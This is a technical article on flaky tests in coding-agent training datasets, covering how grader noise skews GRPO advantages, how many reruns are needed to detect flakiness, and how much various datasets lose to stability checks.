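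In these tasks, a model that changes nothing still passes 95% of the time. Most groups of rollouts would contain only rewards of 1 and provide no training signal. A test that fails half the time does more harm. It has a 25% chance of getting the wrong label, the highest of any flake rate, and the reward is then a coin toss. More than 99% of groups of eight would contain both passes and failures, so the task would look moderately difficult, and a filter that removes tasks the model always or never solves would keep it.

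### Eight correct rollouts

Suppose a model attempts the running example eight times and solves it every time. All the rewards should be 1, which would give every rollout an advantage of 0. With a flake rate of 5%, the chance that all eight pass is $0.95^8$, or 66%, so the chance of at least one false failure is about 34%. Exactly one false failure occurs in about 28% of such groups.

In a group with one false failure, the mean reward is 7/8, or 0.875. The standard deviation is 0.331, a value that *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also derives for a group of eight with one odd result. The advantages are

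$$A_{\text{rejected}} = \frac{0-0.875}{0.331} \approx -2.65, \qquad A_{\text{others}} = \frac{1-0.875}{0.331} \approx +0.38$$

*Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) divides by seven instead of eight when computing the standard deviation, which would change these values to −2.475 and +0.354.

Training now makes every step of one correct rollout less likely, and gives that rollout seven times the weight of each of the others. The rejected patch may be identical to one that passed. Dropping groups with equal rewards, as Golubev and colleagues do, doesn't help, because that filter discards the group if all eight rollouts pass but keeps it if a flaky test fails one of them.

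The flake is equally likely to hit any of the eight rollouts, so each rollout's advantage would average to zero if the grader repeated the whole procedure many times. But each update uses only one set of results.

Partial credit does not remove the problem either. Suppose the reward is the share of tests that pass, so the unlucky rollout gets 39/40 and the others get 1. The gap is 40 times smaller, but so is the standard deviation, and the advantages are still about −2.65 and +0.38. The smaller gap only helps if the algorithm does not divide by the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO omits this step, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic graders. Without the division, the unlucky rollout's advantage would be −0.875 with the all-or-nothing reward and about −0.02 with partial credit.

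The signs reverse when none of the eight rollouts fixes the bug but one passes the test by chance. That rollout gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each, so training strongly reinforces a patch that does not work. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) describes the same effect for models that reach a correct answer by luck.

### Why flakes matter more as the model improves

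A weak model gets most of its zeros for wrong solutions. As it improves, wrong solutions become rarer but flakes do not. Let $p$ be the share of rollouts that are correct and $r$ the probability that the grader rejects a correct one. If wrong solutions never pass, the share of zeros that are false is

$$\frac{pr}{(1-p)+pr}$$

The table uses the running example, where $r$ is 5%.

| Correct rollouts | Zeros that are false |
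|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 4.8% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 90% | 31% |
| 95% | 49% |
| 99% | 83% |

Once the model solves the task in slightly more than 95% of its attempts, most of the failures it learns from are false. Each failure also carries more weight by then. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) reports that as GRPO raised a model's accuracy, failures became rarer and received increasingly large negative advantages.

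Flaky failures can also far outnumber real ones in ordinary software development. *230,439 Test Failures Later* (2024) cites a count in which 22,477 tests failed only because of flakiness, 1,446 failed only because of real faults, and 897 failed for both reasons.

### Fresh, shared and persistent noise

The calculations for groups of eight assume that flaky failures occur independently across rollouts. This is reasonable for failures caused by a thread race or an unseeded random number, but other causes affect many rollouts at once. The same overall failure rate can then produce very different rewards. In each row of this table, 5% of correct rollouts fail.

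| Type of noise | Example | Effect on groups of eight correct rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh on each run | A thread race that goes wrong in 5% of runs | About 34% of groups contain a false failure |
| Shared by a host or time window | A remote service that is down 5% of the time | About 5% of groups get only zeros, if each group runs within one window |
| Persistent for a task | An expired date in one task out of 20 | Every group for that task gets only zeros |

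Shared noise is most harmful when it affects only part of a group. If four of eight correct rollouts run during an outage, those four get an advantage of −1 and the other four get +1, although the difference has nothing to do with their code.

Shared noise is probably common in training tasks. Golubev and colleagues found that the unstable tests in their data mostly called external services or depended on floating-point rounding, and an external service can fail for many sandboxes at once. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* recorded four brief disruptions in its test service across 13 training runs. In the worst one, the average reward signal fell to 0.02, compared with 0.34 over the whole run. Gruber and colleagues treated repeated runs of a test as independent only after removing bulk failures caused by infrastructure.

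The host can have a similar effect. Ding and colleagues reran old evaluations of a coding agent and found seven results on one Django task that differed from the original record in all six reruns. The differences disappeared on a second host. Someone who used only the first host would have thought the new results were stable.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) tested some of these structures with artificial noise in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They reversed the results of one test in one rollout, all tests in one rollout, one test across a whole group, or all tests across a whole group. Reversing every result in a group exactly reverses the advantages. A real outage only turns passes into failures, so an outage that hits a whole group erases the advantages instead. The researchers also drew new noise each time the model encountered a task, so their controlled experiments do not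 represent errors that persist.

Zhang and colleagues provide the best evidence on persistent errors, although the tests they studied were too specific rather than flaky. They followed 512 tasks through three training runs. Of the tasks that the model had never solved in eight attempts before training, 74% had a test that rejects correct fixes. These flawed tasks almost never produced a gradient, because every rollout got 0. Only 20% of the tasks that the model sometimes solved had such a test, but those flawed tasks accounted for a fifth of all the groups that produced a gradient. In those groups, the reward can depend on whether a correct patch happens to match a detail missing from the issue.

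Flakiness can favour some correct solutions over others in the same way. If a test waits two seconds for a server, a correct patch that makes the server start slightly slower will fail more often than one that doesn't. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found 34 problems with flaky tests in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench. In four of them, the flakiness appeared only with solutions other than the reference patch. Gupta and Joshi call an error systematic if it depends on a property of the solution, and random if it does not. A model can learn to write patches that avoid systematic errors, but not random ones.

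## How many repeated runs does it take to find a flaky test?

The most direct way to find a flaky test is to run it on the same code until it has both passed and failed. How long that takes depends on its flake rate. If a test fails with probability $f$ on each run, and the runs are independent, it passes $N$ times in a row with probability $(1-f)^N$. The chance that $N$ runs expose it is therefore

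$$P(\text{at least one failure in } N \text{ runs}) = 1-(1-f)^N$$

This has the same form as the earlier formula for false negatives, but here one test runs many times instead of many tests running once. The flaky test in the running example has a flake rate of 5%. Three runs expose it with a probability of 14%, and ten runs with a probability of 40%. To reach a detection probability $q$, the number of runs must satisfy

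$$N \ge \frac{\ln(1-q)}{\ln(1-f)}$$

For $f$ = 5% and $q$ = 95%, this gives 59 runs. When $q$ = 95%, dividing 3 by the flake rate gives a quick estimate, here 60 runs.

| Flake rate | Found in 3 runs | Found in 10 runs | Found in 100 runs | Runs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 49% | 89% | almost 100% | 14 |
| 5% | 14% | 40% | 99% | 59 |
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 10% | 2,995 |
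| 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.1% | 1% | 29,956 |

### What a clean record rules out

A dataset builder usually has the reverse problem. The reference patch has passed $N$ times, and the builder wants to know how flaky the tests could still be. With 95% confidence, the flake rate is at most

$$f_{\max} = 1-0.05^{1/N}$$

because a test with a higher rate would pass all $N$ runs less than 5% of the time. Three clean passes rule out only flake rates above 63%, and ten rule out only those above 26%. A hundred clean passes bring the limit down to 3%.

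Most tests are stable to begin with, so these limits do not mean that a test with three clean passes is probably very flaky. Suppose 1% of tests have a flake rate of 5% and the rest never flake. Ten runs would remove only 40% of the flaky tests, and about 0.6% of the tests that pass all ten would still be flaky.

A builder normally runs the whole suite each time, so the same formulas apply with $f$ as the chance that at least one test fails on correct code. It takes far fewer runs to notice that a task is unstable than to find every test responsible. In the earlier example of 40 tests with a flake rate of 0.5% each, the suite fails on about 18% of runs, so ten runs have an 87% chance of producing a failure. But each test has only a 5% chance of failing in those ten runs, so the builder would identify about two of the 40. If the builder removed those two, the other 38 would still reject 17%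 of correct solutions. Ten runs would therefore usually be enough to justify dropping this task, but would not find enough of the flaky tests to repair it.

Very rare flakes are hard to find, but they also do little damage. Let $r$ be the probability that a task's suite rejects a correct solution. The task causes harm only if it passes all $N$ runs of the builder's check, so its expected damage is $r(1-r)^N$, which is largest when $r = 1/(N+1)$. For ten runs, the worst value of $r$ is about 9%. Such a task passes the check 39% of the time, so its expected damage is 3.5%.

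After a check of ten runs, the remaining flaky tests therefore reject at most 3.5% of correct solutions on average, whatever the mix of flake rates. This average covers all the tasks the builder started with and counts dropped tasks as causing no rejections. The limit is 10.5% for three runs, 1.2% for 30 and 0.4% for 100. Rejections would reach the limit only if every task had the worst flake rate for that number of runs. If only one task in ten has flaky tests, the limits are ten times lower. The calculation assumes that runs are independent and that the training environment behaves like the one used for the check.

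### Two acceptance rules

Builders and programmers use repeated runs in two ways. The first is to accept a test only if all $N$ runs pass. Gültekin and colleagues used a rule of this type to collect stable tests, which had to give the same result in all 500 runs. The second is to retry a failed test and accept it as soon as it passes. Gruber and colleagues describe this as the most common way developers deal with flaky failures, and many testing tools have a setting for it.

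The two rules treat the same flaky test very differently. This table gives the probability that a test survives a limit of ten runs.

| Flake rate | All ten must pass | Retry until one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | almost 100% |
| 20% | 11% | almost 100% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 80% | almost 0% | 89% |

Requiring every run to pass is the right rule for finding out whether a test is stable. Retrying is useful for finding out whether one particular failure was a flake, which takes far fewer runs because a test that fails 2% of the time will pass its next run 98% of the time. Gruber and colleagues calculated that for most flaky tests that do not depend on order, a single rerun is enough to recognize a flaky failure with 95% confidence. Order-dependent tests needed three. Retries can still take a lot of computing time at scale. Gültekin and colleagues cite a report from SAP that reruns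 for flaky failures take 500 hours of computing a day on the main branch of its HANA database alone.

Retrying failed tests when building a training dataset can show that the reference patch is able to pass, for example after a network outage. But it also lets in flaky tests that will give wrong rewards throughout training, unless the grader retries them too.

The stricter rule has the opposite weakness, because it can discard good tasks when the infrastructure fails. If the sandbox breaks in 1% of runs and the builder counts this as a test failure, a ten-run check will discard about 10% of stable tasks, and a 59-run check about 45%. A sensible compromise is to repeat runs that produced no test result but count every real test failure. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* used a similar approach. It scheduled 11,000 runs for each version of the Qiskit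 library and kept the first 10,000 successful ones, which allowed for network failures and timeouts during installation.

The no-edit check needs repetition as well. With one run on the unfixed code and one with the reference patch, a flaky test can get the fail-to-pass label by chance, with probability $f(1-f)$ as given earlier. With three runs of each kind, the probability falls to $[f(1-f)]^3$. In the earlier example of 10,000 pull requests that only tidy the code, this reduces the expected number of false tasks from 475 to about one. However, three runs usually miss a pass-to-pass test with the same flake rate.

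### What heavy rerunning has found

These formulas need realistic flake rates, and the best evidence comes from studies that ran test suites hundreds or thousands of times. Earlier researchers often counted the runs until a test had both passed and failed. That count depends heavily on luck, so Gruber and colleagues instead estimated each test's pass and failure rates from all of its runs and calculated the detection probability from those rates.

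"An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python" found that exposing a typical flaky test that does not depend on order takes 170 runs for 95% confidence, which corresponds to a flake rate of about 1.7%. Ten runs would find at most a third of these tests on average, and finding 80% would take at least 110. Even after 150 runs, new flaky tests were turning up almost as fast as before. The paper estimates with 95% confidence that its 200 fixed-order runs found at least 61% of these tests.

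FlakeFlagger, the dataset from which Parry and colleagues took their 810 flaky tests, comes from a much longer experiment on 24 Java projects. Its creators ran each project's test suite 10,000 times and restarted the machine after every run. This took more than five years of computing time and still did not find every flaky test. According to the Qiskit paper, ten runs would have found about 26% of the flaky tests in this experiment, 100 runs about 45% and 1,000 runs about 67%.

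About 100 runs find 80% of flaky tests in one study and 45% in the other. The studies cover different projects and languages, and their percentages are also based on different totals, because each study can count only the flaky tests it found. A test that fails once in 5,000 runs will probably appear in the FlakeFlagger total but not in one from 200 runs. A short check therefore finds a smaller share of a longer experiment's total, and no fixed number of runs finds 80% of all flaky tests.

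Flake rates were even lower in the Qiskit experiment, which took about 70 years of processor time. The median was 0.09%. Ten runs would have less than a 1% chance of exposing a test with that rate, and a 95% chance would require about 3,300 runs.

The flake rate is also harder to estimate when failures are rare. Four of the Qiskit tests failed only once in 10,000 runs, which suggests a rate of 0.01%, but the true rate could easily be several times lower. Using the lower end of a 95% confidence interval, the researchers calculated that it could take 169,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing such a test fail again. For a test that failed in 1% of the 10,000 runs, the same cautious method gives 363 runs, close to the 299 in the table above.

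Few dataset builders could run each test that many times, and they would gain little from doing so. A test that fails once in 10,000 runs would wrongly fail about one correct rollout in 10,000. Tests with flake rates of roughly 1% to 20% matter most, because they fail often enough to distort rewards but can still pass a short check.

### Why identical reruns miss some tests

More runs help only if something that can affect the test's result changes between them. If an order-dependent test passes in one order, rerunning the tests in that order will never expose it. The Qiskit researchers kept the order fixed, and they note that their counts exclude failures that occur only in other orders.

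The tool iDFlakies searches for flaky tests by running a suite in random orders, 20 times by default. When a test fails, the tool repeats that order to see whether the test fails again, which helps separate order-dependent tests from other flaky ones. A dataset built with the tool contains 422 flaky tests, about half of them order-dependent.

In the simplest case, one polluter breaks one victim, and half of all random orders put the polluter first. Twenty shuffles would then miss the problem about one time in a million. But Gruber and colleagues found that a typical order-dependent test takes 31 shuffled runs to expose with 95% confidence, so its rarer result appears in only about 9% of orders. This can happen when a victim has many polluters. With ten, it passes only if it runs before all of them, which happens in one of 11 random orders. Rafi and colleagues tried 20 random orders and could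 not reproduce the flakiness of 157 tests that an existing dataset listed as order-dependent.

Finding environment-dependent tests requires changing conditions outside the test suite. Gültekin and colleagues did all 500 of their runs in one configuration, and they acknowledge that this would miss failures caused by a different operating system version, a different language setting or a shortage of resources. The table lists the main conditions a builder can vary.

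| Condition | How to vary it | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Test order | Shuffle the suite, or run tests separately | Polluters, victims and brittle tests |
| Hash seed | Start a new process with a different seed | Tests that expect a set to have a fixed order |
| Date | Move the sandbox's clock forward by a year | Expired dates |
| Host | Use several machines, some hours apart | Hardware differences and temporary outages |
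| Processor share | Give the sandbox less processor time | Short waits and thread races |
| Network | Disconnect it or add delays | Calls to outside services |

Targeted changes of this kind can replace many identical runs. For example, Rafi and colleagues inserted pauses into timing-dependent tests and lengthened each pause by 100 milliseconds at a time until the test failed in all ten runs, although somebody had to work out where to put the pause. Changing the load on the machine is less precise but requires no knowledge of the code. The Qiskit researchers originally ran more tests in parallel than Qiskit's developers normally do, and found fewer flaky tests after they reduced the number running in parallel.

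A task can still be suitable for training if one of its tests fails under a changed condition. A test that fails only when the order changes does no harm if training always runs the full suite in the same order, but it becomes a problem if the trainer later selects a subset of the tests or splits them across machines. A test that needs the network is useless in an offline sandbox but may be acceptable in one with reliable access. Builders should therefore vary the conditions that could differ between their own check and the training run.

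### Failures that come in groups

The detection formulas also assume that each run is independent of the others. The groups that Parry and colleagues found in the FlakeFlagger data contradict a related assumption, that different flaky tests fail independently. They measured how closely two tests were linked by the share of their combined failing runs in which both failed. If one test failed in three runs, and another failed in the same three and two more, they shared three out of five.

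The 45 groups and the 204 tests outside them make about 250 separate patterns of failure, rather than 810. Tests in the same group were often far apart in the code, and a group included tests from about three different Java test classes on average. After networking, the most common cause was an outside dependency, such as a web server that sometimes returned errors. One Spring Boot group appeared to fail because the build did not always install the same version of a library.

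These groups describe tests that failed in the same run, so they are not direct evidence that one run affects the next, and the restarts between runs made that less likely. But an overloaded server or a broken connection often lasts longer than one run of a test suite, so runs that are close together can share a fault. Gruber and colleagues saw this when they ran tests in batches of 20 runs, with the batches several hours apart and spread across machines. More than a quarter of the flaky tests changed their result only between batches.

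Spreading runs across hosts can make a large difference. Suppose a test always fails on 5% of hosts and always passes on the others. Twenty runs on one random host have a 5% chance of exposing the failure, the same as a single run, whereas 20 runs on 20 different hosts have a 64% chance. The Qiskit paper warns that its own calculations have a similar limitation. They assume that runs are independent, so if failures come in clusters, which can leave long stretches without any, the calculated number of runs will be too low.

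When flaky tests fail in groups, a single bad run can reveal many of them at once. But the builder can easily mistake a shared problem for faults in the individual tests. If a hundred tests fail together and then pass together, the builder should look for a shared outage before removing them.

### Predicting flakiness from the code

Because reruns take a lot of time and compute, researchers have tried to train models to recognize flaky tests from their source code alone. Some published results look excellent. They are often reported as an F1 score, which combines the share of flagged tests that are flaky with the share of flaky tests that the model flags. A perfect model scores 1. Flakify, a detector built on a small language model for code, originally scored 0.98 on one dataset and 0.79 on the FlakeFlagger data.

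Gültekin and colleagues found that much of this success came from how the evaluations worked. Flakify's program did not reset the model between rounds of testing, so in later rounds the model had already trained on some of the test examples. Correcting this reduced the FlakeFlagger score from 0.79 to 0.64. When the team also made sure no project appeared in both the training and test data, the score fell to 0.07, below the 0.14 that calling every test flaky would have scored.

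Another weakness of the dataset behind the 0.98 was that its stable examples were flaky tests that developers had repaired, so a model could learn to recognize the repair. *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?* (Berndt, Kessel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the project junit-quickcheck, where most repairs added the same line to reset a counter. Checking only for that line gave an F1 score of 0.96 on this project.

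To remove the shortcut, Gültekin and colleagues kept flaky tests that developers had confirmed and replaced the repaired tests with ones that had been stable in 500 runs. The new dataset has 1,319 flaky and 53,149 stable tests from 57 projects. On projects that were not in the training data, two detectors scored 0.035 and 0.070, compared with 0.054 for calling every test flaky. One detector found only 2% of the flaky tests and the other 12%. When the team allowed tests from the same project in both training and test data, the first detector's score rose to 0.746, apparently because it had learned features of particular projects rather than general signs of flakiness.

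The same two detectors did well on another dataset, FlakeBench, where each found 261 of 263 flaky tests, even in new projects. The flaky tests in FlakeBench mostly have causes visible in the code, such as a fixed wait or an assumption about the order of a set. A detector may therefore work for these types while missing many others.

General-purpose language models had the same difficulty. Berndt, Kessel and colleagues gave test code to GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3-Coder-480b and asked whether each test was flaky. On a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, the best scores were 0.27 on one dataset and 0.17 on the other. Two human reviewers then looked at 50 flaky tests and thought that a good programmer could recognize some types, such as a wrong assumption about order, but not others. In one case, a helper function changed a shared counter, and nothing in the test showed this.

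Newer models would probably do better, but they would still lack information that isn't in the test. An agent with access to the whole project can read the helper functions, run the test and change the environment. Gültekin and colleagues recommend research on such agents, which would use failure logs to decide which conditions to vary.

A test's history can also help predict whether it is flaky. Gruber, Heine and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Flaky Test Prediction using Common Code Evolution and Test History Data*, predicted flakiness from how often a test's result had changed and how much of the code had changed recently. Their best model had an F1 score of 0.955 on 100 flaky and 100 stable tests from one industrial project. In an ordinary project, where perhaps one test in a hundred is flaky, the same model would raise many more false alarms for each flaky test it found. New training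 tasks also have no test history in their new sandboxes. Prediction therefore helps dataset builders more in choosing which tests need extra runs than in choosing which to remove.

### A run budget for 10,000 tasks

Suppose a builder has 10,000 tasks, 50 from each of 200 projects, and one run of a test suite takes three minutes on average. Running each task's suite 59 times with the reference patch would take 590,000 runs, or 29,500 sandbox-hours. Running it 299 times, the number needed to find a test with a flake rate of 1%, would take almost 150,000 hours. Ten thousand runs per task, as in FlakeFlagger, would take five million hours, or about 570 years on one sandbox.

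Checking in stages takes fewer runs. The Qiskit researchers recommend a few runs for routine checks and more for tests with a history of flakiness. After their full runs, they repeated only the tests that had looked suspicious. The plan below applies this idea to the 10,000 tasks, using assumed numbers of suspect and repairable tasks.

| Stage | Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Sandbox-hours |
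|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference patch in the training environment | 10,000 | 5 | 50,000 | 2,500 |
| No-edit check | 10,000 | 3 | 30,000 | 1,500 |
| Reference patch offline, at a later date and with less processor time | 10,000 | 3 | 30,000 | 1,500 |
| More runs for suspects | 1,500 | 50 | 75,000 | 3,750 |
| Long check of tasks worth repairing | 200 | 300 | 60,000 | 3,000 |
| Total | | | 245,000 | 12,250 |

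This takes about 42% of the compute needed to run every task 59 times, and it covers more conditions. The first five runs should use different hosts and different times. If a test fails in one of the three changed environments, the builder should rerun it in that environment, since a second failure suggests environment dependence rather than a random flake.

Five runs per task would expose the flaky test in the running example only 23% of the time, so the plan depends on correctly choosing which tests to suspect. The best evidence is likely to come from other tasks in the same project, which often include the same tests. If 50 tasks share a test and each gets five runs, the test runs 250 times. Even if it fails only 1% of the time, it has a 92% chance of failing at least once in those 250 runs, compared with 5% in the five runs for a single task. The builder only has to record results by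 test name across the project. This works if the test stays flaky from one version to the next, as most of the flaky Qiskit tests did.

Projects with only one or two tasks lack this advantage, but the builder can still look for calls to the network, pauses, threads and random numbers. Gruber and colleagues searched for such calls in records of what each test executed, which also reveals calls hidden in helper functions. They used the search to help people classify known flaky tests, so its accuracy for finding new ones is uncertain, but a false alarm adds only 50 runs. If the search flags the task in the running example, the 55 total runs have a 94% chance of exposing its flaky test.

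The long check is for tasks worth keeping after a flaky test is removed or repaired. After making the change, the builder should run the whole suite 300 times. If the suite still flakes in 1% of runs, this has a 95% chance of catching at least one failure. Running only the suspicious test would be faster, but it could miss problems caused by test order or by the load from other tests. Since dates expire and outside services change, it is also worth rerunning every task's tests a few times shortly before training starts.

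## What share of training tasks is discarded for flakiness?

Three published figures cover only tasks that researchers discarded for unstable results: 2.9%, 6.8% and 9.4%. Each is based on three runs, which miss most tests that rarely fail, so the real share of tasks with a flaky test is probably higher. Other published figures range from about 1% to 80%, but most also include tasks discarded for other faults.

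SWE-rebench V2 discarded 2.9% of the tasks that had passed its other filters for flakiness. Badertdinov and colleagues ran each of these 33,049 tasks three times and kept the 32,079 whose test results did not change. The check removed every remaining task from 84 of the 3,701 projects.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, used a stricter check. Their training method returns a sandbox to an earlier point in a rollout, tries a different action and compares the two outcomes, so they needed sandboxes that behave the same way every time. They ran the reference patch three times in separate sandboxes, each time with a new random seed and test order, and required identical results. This removed 166 of the 2,438 tasks in SWE-Gym (6.8%) and 9.4% of the tasks they had taken from the first SWE-rebench.

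Most of the dropped SWE-Gym tasks had tests that depended on set order, hash seeds or time-zone conversion, and running with new seeds and shuffled orders is a good way to expose such tests. A trainer who fixes the seed and the order would never see many of these failures, so 6.8% is probably more than ordinary training needs to discard. By contrast, if the three runs in the SWE-rebench V2 check used the same order and seed, the check would miss tests that fail only under others.

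Checks that run only the reference patch can also miss tests that are flaky with other solutions. *Large Language Monkeys* reports 34 flaky problems, 11% of the 300 in SWE-bench Lite, found by repeatedly testing model-written solutions. The researchers kept these problems and graded each solution by the majority result of 11 runs. Another problem, from the astronomy library astropy, was flaky on some machines and stable on others, apparently because its environment did not fix the version of every package.

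### What the builders checked themselves

Many builders describe only the basic check, which runs the tests once before the fix and once after it. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, required the reference patch to pass more tests than the original code did. If the rule is applied literally, one flaky failure in the run without the patch could satisfy it, and the average task has 761 tests in which such a failure could occur. Validation and setup took about 200 hours of human work and 10,000 CPU core hours. Their account of this work mentions no repeated runs and gives no flakiness figure, so the later check by Li and colleagues is the best evidence on how many unstable tasks got through.

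Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *R2E-Gym*, built tasks from individual code changes and looked for tests that failed before the change and passed after it. If a change had none, a language model that was shown the reference patch wrote some. The dataset description again mentions no repeated runs and gives no flakiness figure, although generated tests can also be flaky.

Badertdinov and colleagues used the same basic check for the first SWE-rebench, and their description of it does not mention repeated runs either. The team added the three-run check in the second version, which lists it separately in the table of filtering steps.

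In *daVinci-Env*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) present OpenSWE, a set of 45,320 Python tasks, but report no flakiness figure in the main text. They checked each task by running its test script once without the fix and once with it. When a task failed this check, software agents revised its container or test script and tried again. Each retry gives a flaky test another chance to look like a fail-to-pass test. For the flaky test in the running example, the probability of being mistaken for one rises from 4.75% with one attempt to about 22% with five.

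According to *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the builders of Scale-SWE, a Python dataset introduced in *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026), used the standard fail-to-pass check and then inspected 100 sampled tasks by hand. A person reading a task can notice a test that does not match the issue, but would have to run a test many times to see that it sometimes fails.

*SWE-smith* (2025) creates tasks by planting bugs in working code and keeping the tests that catch them. It has 50,000 tasks from 128 projects, an average of about 390 per project. Because tasks from the same project share a test suite, one flaky test could affect hundreds of rewards.

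The strictest published rule comes from *SWE-sweep*, a benchmark rather than a training set, in which agents try to find and fix as many bugs as they can in a project without bug reports. Lieret, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran each project's existing tests ten times and kept only the tests that passed every time. They also ran each bug's hidden tests ten times with the reference patch and removed the bug if any test ever failed. The last stage of filtering reduced 9,057 bugs to 4,068, but it also removed bugs that an agent could not discover from the code, tests that were too specific, and fixes that conflicted with other tests. The filtering table does not show how many bugs were removed for flakiness.

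### Why the losses range from 1% to 80%

Several teams have rechecked datasets that others built. The largest effort is *Scaling Agentic RL*, a July 2026 blog post from Prime Intellect, a company that provides training infrastructure. Prime Intellect ran the reference patches in new sandboxes, retried failures up to ten times, and made separate runs with no edit. The table compares its results with those of the other teams. "Reference patch passes" means that all the required tests passed with the developers' own fix.

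| Dataset | Checked by | Rule | Runs | Before | After | Loss | Flakiness alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-rebench V2 | Badertdinov and colleagues | Same results every time | 3 | 33,049 | 32,079 | 2.9% | Yes |
| SWE-Gym | Li and colleagues | Same results with new seeds and orders | 3 | 2,438 | 2,272 | 6.8% | Yes, including order dependence |
| SWE-rebench | Li and colleagues | Same results with new seeds and orders | 3 | Not given | 1,200 | 9.4% | Yes, including order dependence |
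| R2E-Gym | Prime Intellect | Reference patch passes | Up to 10 retries | 4,578 | 4,522 | 1.2% | Mostly network and timing |
| SWE-Lego | Prime Intellect | Reference patch passes | Up to 10 retries | 4,432 | 4,323 | 2.5% | Not separated |
| Scale-SWE | Prime Intellect | Reference patch passes, no-edit run fails | Up to 10 retries | 20,181 | 17,202 | 14.8% | No |
| Multi-SWE-RL | Prime Intellect | Reference patch passes, no-edit run fails | 2 with the patch | 4,703 | 2,232 | 52.5% | No |
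| SWE-rebench V2 | Prime Intellect | Reference patch passes, broken languages removed | 2 with the patch | 32,079 | 6,275 | 80.4% | No |
| SWE-rebench | Fu and colleagues | Reference patch runs on their machines | Not given | 21,300 | 18,800 | 12% | No |
| R2E-Gym | Liu and colleagues | Fails without the patch, passes with it | Not given | 3,606 | 3,515 | 2.5% | No |
| SWE-rebench V2 | Liu and colleagues | Fails without the patch, passes with it | Not given | 6,584 | 5,308 | 19.4% | No |
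| Scale-SWE | Liu and colleagues | Fails without the patch, passes with it | Not given | 10,909 | 9,038 | 17.2% | No |
| SWE-sweep | Lieret and colleagues | Every run passes, plus other quality checks | 10 | 9,057 | 4,068 | 55% | No |

The rules in the first three rows require only that a test give the same result on every run, while those in the later rows require the reference patch to pass. A test that fails on all three runs can meet the first requirement but not the second. Moving a dataset to new machines causes many such consistent failures, because of missing files, blocked network access or changed package versions. The later rows therefore combine flaky tests with environment-dependent ones and with tasks that no longer work at all.

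Flakiness can hardly explain the 80% loss, because all 32,079 tasks had already given the same results three times for their builders. Prime Intellect removed entire languages whose container images were broken, then removed flaky tasks after two runs of the reference patch, but it does not say how many tasks each step removed. The cleaned set is smaller than the Python part of the original, which has about 6,900 tasks. Liu and colleagues, who seem to have started from the Python tasks, lost only 19% of them.

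The loss of half the tasks in Multi-SWE-RL, which covers seven languages other than Python, also has more than one cause. Prime Intellect dropped tasks that failed either of two runs with the reference patch, and tasks whose tests passed without any edit. A task that needs no edit is useless for training, but its tests may be stable.

Liu and colleagues give the best breakdown. They started with 21,099 tasks from three datasets and lost 3,238 (15%) in a check that only ran the tests. Of these, 310 had no container image, and 583 could not be measured, mostly because the sandbox failed or the test suite did not start. The other 2,345 failed the check itself, and in 1,652 of those the reference patch did not make the required tests pass. Some of these failures may have been flaky, but others probably came from tests that always fail in the new environment. The team did not count flaky tasks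 separately. At a later stage, it retried a sample of failed runs with fewer sandboxes running at once, and about one in five succeeded, so such checks can also discard sound tasks.

The share discarded also depends on how the pool was filtered before the flakiness check. The 2.9% loss from SWE-rebench V2 came near the end of a process that started with 29.5 million pull requests. Early filters left 583,809 of them, and only 41,349 of those had a working environment and at least one fail-to-pass test. The runs at that stage would already have removed many tasks with frequently failing tests, but nobody counted them as flaky. Similarly, Prime Intellect's SWE-Lego pool contained only "resolved" tasks. If this means that an agent had already passed their tests, it would help explain why so few failed later.

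The 1.2% loss from R2E-Gym is also hard to interpret because Prime Intellect does not say how many failures a task could have and still stay in the dataset. It retried failures to separate flaky tasks from broken ones and ran second passes to find unstable tasks. If one successful run was enough to keep a task, most flaky tasks would have survived. The discarded 1.2% would then mainly be tasks whose tests could not pass in Prime Intellect's sandboxes at all, and the share of flaky tasks could be much higher.

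Where two teams checked the same dataset by similar rules, their results are closer. They discarded 1.2% and 2.5% of R2E-Gym, and 14.8% and 17.2% of Scale-SWE, although Liu and colleagues started from smaller pools. This suggests that much of the difference between datasets is real, but that it reflects how well their tasks still work when moved to new machines. For flakiness itself, the best estimate remains about 3% to 9% of tasks after three runs.

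### Which tasks disappear

Even a small loss can change what a model practises if it falls mostly on a few projects. Prime Intellect reports that the 56 tasks dropped from R2E-Gym, 1.2% of the total, mostly had network- or timing-sensitive tests from aiohttp and tornado, two Python libraries for asynchronous network programs. The dataset covers only ten projects. If aiohttp and tornado had, say, 500 tasks between them and accounted for 50 of the drops, they would lose 10% of their tasks while the other eight projects lost almost none.

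The bias from discarding tasks depends on which flakiness check is used. Li and colleagues mostly removed tasks with ordering, hashing and time-zone problems, which can occur in any kind of program. They do not report how the 166 removed tasks were spread across the 11 projects in SWE-Gym, so readers cannot tell whether some kinds of software were affected more than others. Almost a third of the pool comes from the data-analysis library pandas, and another 343 tasks come from moto, which imitates Amazon's cloud services.

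A strict check is most likely to discard tasks where the bug itself is intermittent. In the earlier example, a thread bug makes its test fail in 70% of runs on the unfixed code. The test has a 34% chance of failing in all three of three no-edit runs, so a builder who requires it to fail every time would discard the task about two times in three. With ten runs, the builder would discard it 97% of the time. More careful checking therefore gives a model fewer chances to learn to fix race conditions.

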